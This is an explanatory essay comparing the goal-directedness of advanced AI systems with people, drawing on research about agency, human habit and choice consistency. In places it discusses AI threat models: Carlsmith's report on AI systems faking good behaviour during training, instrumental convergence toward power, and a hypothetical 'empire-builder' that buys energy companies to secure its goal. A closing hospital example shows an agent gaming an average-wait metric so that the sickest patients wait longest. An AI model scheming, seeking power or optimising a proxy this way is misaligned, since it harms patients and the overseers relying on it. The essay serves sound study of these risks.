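# How goal-directed advanced AI systems will be compared with people, and whether goal-driven and loosely organised systems would coexist

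## What makes one system more goal-directed than another?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system keeps working towards particular outcomes as circumstances change. Psychologists, biologists and engineers have applied the idea to animals, people and machines. It is especially important in the study of artificial intelligence, because many arguments that advanced AI could endanger humanity depend on the assumption that systems will pursue some outcome persistently and find new routes when people block the old ones.

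People are an imprecise standard of comparison because they hold goals, sometimes for decades, but habit, impulse and circumstance drive much of what they do. An advanced AI system could be goal-driven, with a stable set of goals governing nearly all its behaviour, including the search for new ways to reach them. It could also be highly capable but loosely organised, with behaviour produced by many partly independent processes, only some of them guided by explicit goals. Researchers disagree about which kind developers will build, whether the two could coexist over time, and which would be more dangerous. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of the term "goal-directed", which covers several properties that usually occur together in people but need not do so in machines.

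### Four ways to keep a room at 68 degrees

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a critique of the argument that AI poses an existential risk, describes a hypothetical line of machines that all control the temperature of one room. This section uses four machines along that line as an example, each with a target of 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

- The thermostat holds a metal strip that bends as the room cools. Below 68 degrees the strip closes a switch and the furnace runs; above 68 the switch opens.
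- The rulebook is a computer running several thousand if-then rules that engineers wrote in advance. If the July sun is on the south window, it lowers the blind. If the window is open and the room is below 66, it shuts the window.
- The scheduler contains a model of the house and receives a weather forecast. Every hour it simulates thousands of timetables for the furnace, blinds and windows over the coming day, scores each by how far the predicted temperature strays from 68, and carries out the best one. When its predictions miss, it corrects the model.
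- The empire-builder has no limit on its means. It insulates the house, pays for research into better insulation, and buys up energy companies so that the furnace never lacks fuel.

### What a system does and how it does it

On a mild day all four rooms are at 68 degrees, and a visitor with a thermometer could not tell the machines apart. All four machines are goal-directed by one old standard. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recounts how Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, pioneers of the study of control and feedback, showed that goal-directedness can be a structural property of a system that, like a thermostat, senses a gap between the current state and a target state and acts to reduce it.

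Behavioural accounts base goal-directedness on whether a system still reaches the outcome when conditions change. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with two programs that play perfect tic-tac-toe. One searches through the possible moves and counter-moves, and the other looks up each position in a giant table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The searching program still plays optimally, but the table loses to almost anyone. On this view, attributing a goal to a system means predicting what it will do in new circumstances.

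The same test distinguishes the four machines. Suppose an electrician's mistake makes the heat command cool the room. The thermostat keeps sending the heat command as the room gets colder. So does the rulebook, unless an engineer anticipated the fault. The scheduler's predictions become inaccurate, so it corrects its model and starts sending the opposite command.

The same behaviour can still fit several goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that runs towards cheese wants this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. Similarly, if someone holds a lamp next to the thermostat's sensor, the room goes cold, so "keeps the sensor at 68" describes the thermostat better than "keeps the room at 68". A system that fails to reach an outcome may still have that outcome as its goal but lack the ability to achieve it. And a system with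 some other goal may behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal.

On mechanistic accounts, therefore, a system is goal-directed if it represents outcomes internally and uses those representations to choose its actions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests that a hallmark of goals is that they combine with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour flexibly. For example, a runner who aims to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. The scheduler has this property to a small degree, since a new fact about afternoon sun changes how it runs the furnace, but the thermostat has no way to represent such a fact.

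Measuring goal-directedness from a system's internals is also difficult, because very different mechanisms can underlie the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. From this result and several conceptual problems, they conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that any score reflects only how well a chosen model of agency fits the system.

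The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than that. Networks from separate training runs can store the same solution in different places, so reading raw weights across hundreds of them with a classifier is harder than studying one system closely. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, closely studied a language-model agent (a language model that takes many actions in sequence towards a task) as it crossed a grid with walls. They compared its moves with the best possible ones, then trained probes on its internal activity. The probes recovered plans several moves long and a coarse map that roughly marked the agent's position and the goal. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with what the probes found. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes going further,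 with tests that intervene on a system, as in the simple case of turning a thermostat's dial, to distinguish a mechanism that stores a goal from the mere appearance of one.

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, distinguishes a system's own goals from its design objectives, the things that designers or evolution selected it to do well at. Insects, for example, sustain complex societies without understanding what their instincts achieve. Similarly, the rulebook's engineers cared about 68 degrees, but the rulebook only applies their rules. *A Matter of Time* (2026) is stricter and ties goal-directedness to an autonomous organisation's tendency to maintain the conditions of its own existence. On that account, entering a target number into any of the four machines is not enough to give it a goal of its own. Ngo's notion is less demanding and fits the debate about AI better,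 since an aim that began as a designer's instruction can still organise a system's planning.

### Final goals and the utility maximiser

A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes final goals as an agent's reason for being, the ends that all its other activity serves. The empire-builder's final goal is the warm room, and the energy companies are instrumental goals.

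A utility maximiser is an idealised agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value on one fixed scale. The scale is a utility function *U*, which gives every possible outcome *o* a number. The expected utility of an action *a* weights each of those numbers by the probability of the outcome if the agent takes that action:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Let *U* be 1 if the room stays at 68 all year and 0 otherwise. Suppose that running the furnace succeeds with probability 0.95, adding a backup generator raises this to 0.99, and owning the gas supplier raises it to 0.995. A maximiser choosing among the three buys the supplier. Neither the cost nor the neighbours' heating affects the choice, because *U* includes neither. For many utility functions, a maximiser has a reason to control anything that gives it leverage, which is why Grace treats utility maximisation as the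 notion of goal-directedness that makes a large class of goals dangerous. However, almost any behaviour fits some utility function, so the definition excludes little.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) sets out in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine could care only about room temperature. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower claim, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the disaster scenarios based on this idea highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Armstrong's claim is about which minds are possible, and a possible mind can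 still be an unlikely product of evolution or training.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as survival, resources and self-improvement. How strong a version of the thesis is true remains in dispute. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises the claim that power is one of these goals and finds an element of truth in it. But the claim may predict little, because without knowing an agent's final goals one cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough to support the case for existential risk. Much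 also depends on the agent. Owning a gas field would help the scheduler hold the room at 68 degrees, but it can only choose among furnace settings, blinds and windows.

### Ngo's six dimensions

Ngo breaks agency down into six abilities, each a matter of degree, as a starting point for analysis, and does not claim that the list is complete. One is self-awareness, which means the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. An AI that learned only from abstract third-person data might lack this. It could have an excellent model of physics or society that does not include itself. Another is planning, which means considering a wide range of courses of action, including long ones. A highly intelligent system can still plan narrowly if its training exercised only restricted kinds of plan, such as solving one subproblem and then the next.

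Ngo uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes. People do this only in part, since they also follow rules such as "do not lie" without working out the results each time. Scale is sensitivity to effects over large distances and long periods. A system without it may pursue its goal well but ignore any effects more than a week away. Ngo expects training environments to be small compared with the world, so an AI would develop large-scale goals only by generalising from smaller ones.

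Coherence means that the whole system is unified behind the single plan it judges best. A person torn between a diet and a dessert temporarily lacks coherence, as does a committee whose members want different things. Flexibility is the ability to change plans as circumstances change. Inflexible behaviour is called "sphexish", after the digger wasp *Sphex*, which is known for repeating a fixed routine even when it no longer makes sense. Ngo adds the less obvious case of a plan that many AIs devise together but that is carried out by a single AI unable to rethink it.

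The four machines come out roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Rulebook | Scheduler | Empire-builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | None | None | Slight: it models the effects of its commands, but not its own existence | High |
| Planning | None | None: rules fire one at a time | Moderate: many plans, all for one house and one day | High |
| Consequentialism | None | None: the engineers weighed the outcomes beforehand | High, within a short list of actions | High |
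| Scale | One room, now | One house, now | One house, one day | Whole industries, decades |
| Coherence | Trivial: it has no parts that could conflict | Moderate: rules can clash | High | Uncertain: it depends on how well the holdings work together |
| Flexibility | Very low | Low outside the cases the engineers foresaw | Moderate | High |

In Ngo's examples, a calculator probably has none of the six abilities, while a GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent because it reroutes drivers around congestion. Most animals have self-awareness, consequentialism and coherence to various degrees. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) as traditionally pictured, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, has all six. A group of specialised AIs could also be much more agentic than any of its members. The ratings don't cover what a system's goals are, so an AI could rate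 highly on all six with the goal of remaining subordinate to people, and might then never seek influence.

### Pseudo-agents

Grace instead starts with the ideal utility maximiser and asks how close real systems come to it. No real system can match it, because exact utility maximisation requires more computation than any physical system can perform. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes towards certain outcomes without being a utility maximiser. People are pseudo-agents, and so is the empire-builder, which must also guess and approximate but is much closer to the ideal than the thermostat is.

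Grace places "weak pseudo-agents" somewhere short of people on this spectrum. They make an outcome much more likely but behave less like a maximiser than a person does. For instance, they may not look for new ways to reach the outcome or modify themselves to pursue it more consistently. Grace's example is a machine made entirely of reflexes (if the body is in the hallway, move north) that reliably tidies a house. The rulebook is a machine of this sort. Nothing in it optimises for 68 degrees, so there is no reason to expect it to produce a plan to buy a gas company. Nothing pushes it to become more coherent over time either, unless some of its rules rewrite the rules.

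That matters for the wider debate because it shows that a system can be useful without maximising. In a house whose quirks the engineers knew well, the rulebook might hold the temperature as steadily as the scheduler does. Grace also doubts that goal-directedness is a single spectrum. A tendency to modify oneself towards greater coherence is a different property from consistency in judging options, and calling both "more agentic" hides the difference.

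### Clean and messy goal-directedness

*Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness by how a system is organised internally. A system with clean goal-directedness has something like a slot for its goal, and it uses separate knowledge, reasoning and skills to pursue whatever the slot contains. In a system with messy goal-directedness, the pursuit of goals emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires triggered by particular situations, and the goals are hard to separate from the beliefs or abilities. Carlsmith admits to not being fully clear on the distinction, and even the cleanest computation consists of small local steps that have no goal of their own.

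The scheduler is clean because its target is stored as a single number. If that number is changed from 68 to 60, all its forecasting and simulation works towards 60. In the rulebook, the 68 is implicit in thousands of rules, and most of them would have to be rewritten for a new target. The thermostat is also clean, since its target is set on a dial, but it has very little machinery for pursuing that target, so a clean layout does not make a system strongly goal-directed. A messy system can also be strongly goal-directed. An empire-builder that had grown by absorbing other firms' software could be thoroughly messy and still buy the gas field. Carlsmith makes the same point about people, who are messy but still seek power.

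The distinction does affect how easily a system could switch goals. Carlsmith compares two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a tender-hearted animal advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal welfare, while Fred enjoys the work. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion affects how he handles the animals whatever he has resolved to do. In a messy mind, values and abilities are partly the same thing, so we can't expect such a system to perform exactly as before if it switches or hides its goal.

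### Relative and absolute coherence

Coherence, a single row in the table above, has at least two meanings, as a dispute in 2026 showed. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, asked whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing wrong goals or by doing things that serve no goal. It measured incoherence as the share of a model's error that varies from one attempt to the next. On the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that by this measure a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent, and so would a rock. Replies from the study's side, beneath the post, conceded part of this, granting that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name and that the study had left out other kinds of coherence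 that matter for safety.

A commenter in the same discussion then distinguished relative from absolute coherence. Relative coherence is how well a system coordinates its parts compared with what small rearrangements of those parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is how much the system can put together at all. The commenter suggested that Google had more relative coherence when it had fewer than ten employees, although it can do far more now. Similarly, someone who has crammed a mathematics textbook can solve new problems, but the new knowledge connects poorly with the old.

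*Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (tsvibt, 2022) had earlier made nearly the same distinction. It measures one kind of coherence down from perfectly efficient agency, as the absence of waste, and the other up from a rock, as the abilities a mind can combine. tsvibt expects the two to converge eventually, since a mind that keeps gaining and connecting abilities leaves fewer opportunities unused. The Google example suggests that convergence could take a long time, because each new part adds ways for the parts to be poorly coordinated.

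A thermostat has high relative coherence because its strip and switch leave nothing to rearrange. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) accordingly places a thermostat in the "supercoherent" but unintelligent corner of a graph. The empire-builder might run its mines and laboratories badly, with two subsidiaries bidding against each other for the same gas field, and so have poor relative coherence. It would still direct more activity towards keeping the temperature at 68 degrees than every thermostat in the country.

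### Comparison with a person

A householder who likes the room at 68 pursues that goal much less coherently than the scheduler does. She forgets to shut the window, turns the heating down after a large bill, and sometimes decides that she would rather have fresh air. The scheduler has none of these lapses. But she is more goal-directed on scale, flexibility and self-awareness. She can insulate the loft, move house or campaign for cheaper gas, and she knows that the room will go cold if someone cuts off her supply. The scheduler plans one day ahead and has no representation of being unplugged.

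Whether the scheduler is "more goal-directed than a human" therefore depends on the dimension. One system is more goal-directed than another without qualification only if it rates at least as high on all six dimensions and higher on at least one. The scheduler and the householder each rate higher than the other on some dimension, so this test does not rank them. A single overall score would require weights for the six dimensions, and the concept of a goal gives no basis for choosing them.

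How much weight each criterion gets can depend on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants dependable heating will care a lot about coherence and little about scale. Scale matters more in the argument from instrumental convergence. Ngo limits its dangerous form to agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from power, and which keep pursuing the intermediate goals even when this leads to extreme outcomes. By that standard, an empire-builder whose subsidiaries work against each other is a serious concern, while an orderly scheduler is a minor one.

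## How strongly goal-directed are people?

Psychologists and economists have for decades measured lapses such as forgetting to shut a window. They have compared what people intend with what they do, estimated how much of a day runs on habit, and tested whether people's choices fit one stable ranking. People do much better than chance on these measures but fall well short of an ideal agent, and a person who does well on one measure may do poorly on another.

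### From intention to action

People who already run tend to intend to run, so a correlation between intentions and behaviour doesn't show that the intentions cause anything. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) addressed this problem by collecting 47 experiments in which randomly chosen participants received a treatment that strengthened an intention, and their later behaviour was compared with a control group's. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but scored higher on behaviour than about 64%.

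Intentions therefore affect behaviour, but behaviour changes much less than intentions do. The 0.36 may also overstate the effect of intentions. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, a review by Conner and Norman (2025), describes 15 further experiments in which the treatment barely changed intentions (0.07) but behaviour still shifted by 0.20. Some treatments evidently work in other ways, perhaps by making people more confident that they can act. Intentions had a weaker effect in 11 experiments on exercise, where a rise of 0.45 in intentions produced a change of only 0.15 in behaviour.

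Studies that ask people what they intend to do and later check what they did have found similar results. Across 465 of these studies, the correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.42, so intentions accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation falls to 0.22 in studies that allow for past behaviour, because part of the apparent follow-through is people carrying on as before.

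People who don't act on an intention may hold the goal firmly but lack the means to reach it. Conner and Norman report that intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, possibly because the same goal is harder to reach with less time and money. Intentions also predict behaviour better when they are stable. In one study, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people whose intentions fluctuated.

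### Habit

A lot of behaviour needs no new intention. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, gave students watches that chimed every hour, and at each chime the students wrote down what they were doing and thinking. The researchers counted a behaviour as a habit if the student did it just about every day and usually in the same place. Habits made up 35% of behaviour among 70 students who kept the diary for one day, and 43% among 209 students who kept it for up to two days and could list several activities at once. In the smaller study, the students' thoughts matched what they were doing 40% of the time during habits, compared with 70% during other behaviour. Neal, Wood and Quinn (2006), in *Habits a repeat performance*, report that habits made up about 45% of behaviour in diary studies that also covered people outside universities.

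A newer estimate is higher. For *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia, six times a day for a week, how automatic their actions were. They separated starting something out of habit, such as getting into the car at eight, from carrying it out by habit, such as changing gear without thinking. Participants started 65% of their actions habitually and carried out 88% habitually. The earlier studies instead inferred habit from how often and where people did things, so the higher estimate doesn't mean that people have become more habitual since 2002.

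Habit and goal pursuit often overlap. In the same study, 76% of actions matched what the person intended, and *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought* (Rebar, 2025) adds that 67% of the habitual ones did too. People repeat actions that have served some purpose, and the repeated actions become habits. A person's habits are therefore a little like the rulebook that kept the room at 68 degrees, except that the person laid down most of the rules while pursuing earlier goals. Like the rulebook, habits can fail when circumstances change, so a driver who has changed jobs may set off for the old office. Replacing a habit is slow because a new one takes about two months of daily repetition to form, though the time ranged from 4 to 335 days in one study.

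The 76% could be too high, because people are poor judges of why they act. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* reports an experiment with 809 adults on helping behaviour and a study that tracked coffee drinking among 112 American students. It found that habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but that participants' explanations emphasised the inner states. People who overlook habit in this way may also report an intention that played no part in what they did.

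But deliberating more can make people worse at achieving a goal. Rebar describes a 2017 experiment in which people with an incentive to perform well tended to drop their habits and think about what they were doing, and those who did so performed worse.

### Testing for a stable ranking

Economists ask whether a person's choices could all come from one consistent ranking of outcomes. For example, a shopper might have €10 a week to spend on apples and pears, and their prices change between the first week and the second.

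| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apples €1, pears €2 | €10 | €8 | 2 apples and 4 pears |
| Week 2: apples €2, pears €1 | €8 | €10 | 4 apples and 2 pears |

In week 1 she pays €10 for the pear-heavy basket when the apple-heavy one costs €8, so she seems to prefer the pears. In week 2 she buys the apple-heavy basket even though the pear-heavy one is cheaper. No single ranking in which more fruit is better than less is consistent with both choices.

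The critical cost efficiency index is the usual measure of how serious such contradictions are. For a given number *e* between 0 and 1, a choice counts as evidence of a preference over another basket only if that basket cost no more than *e* times what the person spent. The index is the largest *e* for which the contradictions disappear, so an index of 1 means there were none. The shopper's index is 0.8. If her budget counts as €8 in each week, the rejected basket costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, and her choices are compatible with liking the two baskets equally. This means she wasted up to a fifth of her money by being inconsistent.

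Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave this kind of test to 1,182 Dutch adults from a panel designed to represent the population. Each made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to be chosen. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time. The average index was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for simulated people who chose at random. By a common rule of thumb, a score above 0.95 is close enough to count as maximising some utility function. 45.2% of participants passed that threshold, and 22.8% had no contradictions at all.

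Consistency is a modest standard, because someone who puts every point in the blue account scores a perfect 1 even when blue is more expensive and switching to the cheaper account would offer the same chance of a larger prize. When Choi and colleagues adjusted the test to penalise such choices, the average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, similarly found that most people's choices fitted some utility function but not subjective expected utility, the standard theory in which people weight outcomes by how likely they think they are. Most people in these experiments therefore had something like a ranking, but fell short of the utility maximiser in the formula given earlier.

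Consistency in one setting is also a poor predictor of consistency in another. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, tested 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain on 22 decisions like the Dutch ones, and compared the results with their meat and vegetable purchases over two years. The average consistency index was almost identical in the two settings, at 0.941 and 0.946, but individual shoppers' scores in the experiment were not correlated with their scores in the shop.

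The high supermarket score may not reflect much maximising either. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares across the different months or decisions, and checked whether the real order was more consistent than the shuffled ones. It clearly was for 77% of people in the experiment but for only 23% in the supermarket. One possible reason is routine. A customer who spends about half the budget on meat every month will look consistent in any order, even if they ignore prices.

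### Aims that last a lifetime

These methods detect lapses better than they detect persistence. An hourly diary records "studying" or "writing" but misses the ten-year project that the hour is part of. A scientist who sits down at the same desk every morning is counted as acting from habit, though that habit may be the main reason the project gets finished.

People can sustain a project for decades. Thomas Clarkson won a Cambridge essay prize in 1785 for arguing against slavery, helped to found a society against the slave trade two years later, and was still campaigning in the 1840s. But he gave up for about ten years after his health failed in 1794, and spent much of that time farming. The society stopped meeting for several of those years, but William Wilberforce kept bringing motions against the trade in Parliament for much of the period, and Clarkson rejoined the campaign when the society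 revived in 1804. Allies and institutions can make up for many of an individual's lapses. Salaries, deadlines and colleagues keep people working towards an aim on days when they would rather do something else, and a successor can take over when someone dies.

Some statistical evidence suggests that people also persist with goals over the long term in ordinary life. In a study that Conner and Norman review, people's intentions to eat healthily predicted changes in their diet six years later, with a correlation of 0.29 after allowing for past behaviour. Intentions that had stayed the same over the first six months predicted the change better than less stable ones.

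### Differences between people

People vary widely in how much of their behaviour is habitual. In the larger of the two diary studies by Wood and colleagues, an average of 43% of a student's recorded behaviour was habitual, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. If the shares follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the students fell between 24% and 62%. With about 30 recorded behaviours per student, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 9 points. In the newer study, two of the 105 participants said that they always acted intentionally and never out of habit.

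Scores for consistent choice also vary. In the Dutch study, older, poorer and less educated people scored lower on average, with the largest gap, about 5 percentage points, between old and young. Choi and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for income and education, a one-standard-deviation higher score for the person in charge of a household's finances was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. They take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions. The supermarket results are evidence against such a general ability, but a narrower skill with financial choices could explain both findings.

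A single test is a poor way to rank individuals, however. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) examined eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. When 148 people took the same tests twice, the agreement between their two scores was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the format, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. Agreement was low mainly because people differ too little on these tests for the scores to tell them apart reliably.

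The human level of goal-directedness is therefore a range on each dimension, and the same person can be near the top on one and near the bottom on another. The choice of comparison makes a large difference. Researchers now give similar consistency tests to AI models, and a model with a perfect score on the Dutch test would only tie with almost a quarter of the participants. A model that kept one aim for sixty years would match a much rarer kind of person.

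### One coffee or ten

Richard Ngo, who proposed the six dimensions of agency, points out that someone who wants a coffee doesn't order ten to raise the chance that at least one arrives. An agent whose utility is 1 if a coffee arrives and 0 otherwise would order ten. If each order succeeds 99% of the time and orders fail independently, ten orders make success almost certain, and the spare coffees don't lower the agent's utility.

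People may order only one coffee because they also care about money, and Ngo accepts that this explains some cases. Suppose a coffee costs €3 and is worth €5 to the customer. If nine more orders raised her chance of getting one by 1%, they would be worth 5 cents to her and cost €27, so she would order only one even if she perfectly maximised everything she wants. But people often order one coffee even when the expense doesn't matter to them, because they think of the task as getting a coffee, not as making the probability of getting one as high as possible. The goal comes with a context, which includes the usual café and the usual ways of ordering. If the café is closed for a week, most people are content to drink tea.

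People pursue a goal in a wider range of circumstances when the stakes are higher. A parent whose child urgently needs a medicine may well ring ten pharmacies. Some people, Clarkson among them, have goals that they pursue far outside any familiar setting. So people are capable of extreme measures but take them for only a few of their goals. A system can therefore be competent and reliable at thousands of tasks without searching for every means that would make success slightly more likely. To search that way, it would also have to be disposed to pursue its goal beyond the circumstances in which the goal normally applies. Ngo sees no reason why an AI couldn't hold all its goals the way people hold the goal of getting a coffee, though he is unsure whether training would produce such a system.

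### Humanity's rise without a plan

Ngo also observes, less reassuringly, that humanity gained control of the planet without anyone planning over centuries. Individuals made slightly better tools or explored slightly further than their parents had, mostly for reasons to do with their own lives. Other people copied what worked, and the gains accumulated. Many of these individuals did want power or status, but Ngo suggests that evolution may have given people a direct drive for such things, so they didn't need to work out that power would help them achieve some larger aim.

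Agents with small goals can have large effects if there are many of them and they can build on one another's work. Other species lost their habitats to human activity, and it made little difference to them that no human had intended the overall result. Evidence that an AI system plans only a few days ahead is therefore weak evidence that a large population of such systems would change little.

Some goal-directedness was still necessary, because making a spear or crossing a strait takes planning, flexibility and persistence over days or weeks. Systems as simple as thermostats could not have done it. The process was not aimed at any particular outcome. For example, nobody chose the climate that two centuries of burning coal and oil have produced, and people who dislike it have found it hard to change.

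Reaching one chosen outcome on that scale takes stronger goal-direction. Smallpox had killed people for centuries when the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate it in 1967. The campaign had to track outbreaks across dozens of countries and change its methods when mass vaccination alone proved insufficient. The last natural case occurred ten years later. The people who worked on the campaign were presumably no better than anyone else at pursuing everyday goals, such as keeping appointments or sticking to a diet.

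## How much would an advanced AI attend to its own goals?

The smallpox campaign could change course because its staff checked whether their methods were working. This checking is part of meta-goal attention, the share of its thinking that a system spends on its own goals. Such attention involves three jobs. Monitoring is checking whether the present activity still serves the goal. Arbitration is deciding which of two conflicting goals takes priority. Revision is considering whether the system should have the goal at all.

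A system can do one of these jobs well and the others poorly or not at all. The scheduler that kept a room at 68 degrees monitors constantly, but it has only one goal and cannot revise it. A student who spends years wondering how to live but keeps missing deadlines does a lot of revision and little monitoring.

### What people leave undone

Anna Salamon's essay *Humans are not automatically strategic* (2010) lists useful habits that people adopt only deliberately. They don't automatically ask what they are trying to achieve, how they could tell whether they had achieved it, or whether they really want it. They rarely test unfamiliar methods while tracking which ones work. Some people type for hours a day with two fingers and never try a typing tutor. Others train for years "to make money" without first spending a few hours comparing salaries.

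Salamon compares people's failure to pursue goals effectively to an eight-year-old failing a calculus test. Most possible answers are wrong, so the child's failure doesn't need to be explained by a hidden fear of success. Most ways of pursuing a goal are also ineffective, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard towards the few that work well. Knowing a better way often isn't enough to change behaviour, because abstract reasoning has limited control over the motives that drive it. For example, someone can understand that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still be afraid to step onto it.

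The essay relies on everyday observation, and there is little data to check it against. Chang and colleagues (2017) note that few researchers have studied how people monitor their progress or how likely they are to do it. More is known about what happens when people are prompted to monitor it. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, pooled 138 experiments that randomly assigned 19,951 participants to a treatment encouraging monitoring or to a control group. The treatments raised how often people monitored their progress by 1.98 standard deviations and goal attainment by 0.40. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person monitored more often than about 98% of the control group and did better at reaching the goal than about 66%. The effect was larger when people physically recorded their progress or reported it to others.

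Such a large rise in monitoring suggests that the control groups were monitoring much less than they could have, which supports Salamon. The benefit was smaller and less reliable than the rise in monitoring. In one experiment that Harkin and colleagues describe, dieters who left their chocolate wrappers on the table ate fewer chocolates than dieters who threw them into a half-full bin. But heart patients who weighed themselves daily had no better quality of life after a year, and people who carried an ultraviolet meter spent longer in the sun and got more sunburn.

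### Checking at every step

Machines could do far more monitoring than people. A language-model agent can keep its instructions in a written plan, reread them before every action, and store a record of what it has tried. A second copy of the model can compare that record with the instructions. The gap Salamon describes between reasoning and motivation may also be narrower in such an agent, because the result of a check can be added directly to the text the model uses to produce its next action.

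When an AI checks its goals, it uses computation that could otherwise go into the task. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, picture an agent's plan as a stack, with its broadest goals at the top and its current activity at the bottom. The agent "steps back" when it drops some of the lower items and plans again from a higher one. Ideally, it does this exactly when a new plan, made with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. If it steps back too early, it only works out the same plan again, and if it steps back too late, it has wasted effort on a plan that it will abandon. An agent could get the timing right by replanning from every level before every action, but Lucassen and colleagues expect that to be slow and take a lot of computation, so real agents would only approximate it.

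A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose a check costs as much as *c* ordinary steps, the plan goes wrong with probability *p* at each step, and the agent checks every *k* steps. A failure then goes unnoticed for about *k*/2 steps, so the extra cost per step is roughly:

extra cost = *c*/*k* + *pk*/2

This is lowest when *k* = √(2*c*/*p*). If a check costs as much as two steps and the plan goes wrong once in 400 steps, the agent should check every 40 steps, and checks and wasted work add about 10% to the cost of the job. Checking at every step would triple the cost. If checks were a hundred times cheaper relative to steps, the best interval would fall to 4 steps. Cheaper computer chips alone wouldn't shorten the interval for an agent whose steps are also computation, because checks and steps would get cheaper together. Frequent checks make most sense when steps are expensive, such as those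 that move ambulances or spend a hospital's money.

The model assumes that a check catches every failure. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) argues that reflection improves reliability only when it comes with verification, such as an empirical test, human feedback or a formal proof. A second copy of an AI system has the same training as the first, so it may approve the same mistake. A shortage of outside evidence could therefore limit useful monitoring even when computation is plentiful.

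### An agent told to shorten hospital waits

Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to shorten waiting times in its emergency department, and the agent does none of the three jobs. It starts on a new staff rota, finds errors in the staffing records, and begins to correct them. Nothing prompts it to return to the instruction. Three weeks later, the records are accurate but waiting times haven't changed.

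With monitoring, the agent compares the average wait each evening with the week before. It soon drops the records and tries changing the order in which patients see the doctor. One morning a single doctor has six patients: five with minor problems that take 10 minutes each, and one seriously ill patient who needs 60 minutes. If the doctor sees the seriously ill patient first, the average wait is about 67 minutes. If the doctor sees the minor cases first, it is 25 minutes. The agent adopts the second order, so the sickest patients now wait longest. Monitoring has made the agent much better at lowering the average, but the average was a poor measure of what the hospital wanted.

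Suppose the hospital adds that no urgent patient should wait more than 15 minutes. An agent without arbitration might follow whichever instruction it read last, and switch between rules during the day. Arbitration lets it treat the 15-minute limit as fixed and lower the average wait as far as the limit allows. The doctor sees one minor case, then the seriously ill patient, then the other four. The urgent patient waits 10 minutes and the average is about 58. Monitoring and arbitration both help the agent pursue its goals more effectively, since it wastes less effort and no longer undermines one goal while pursuing another.

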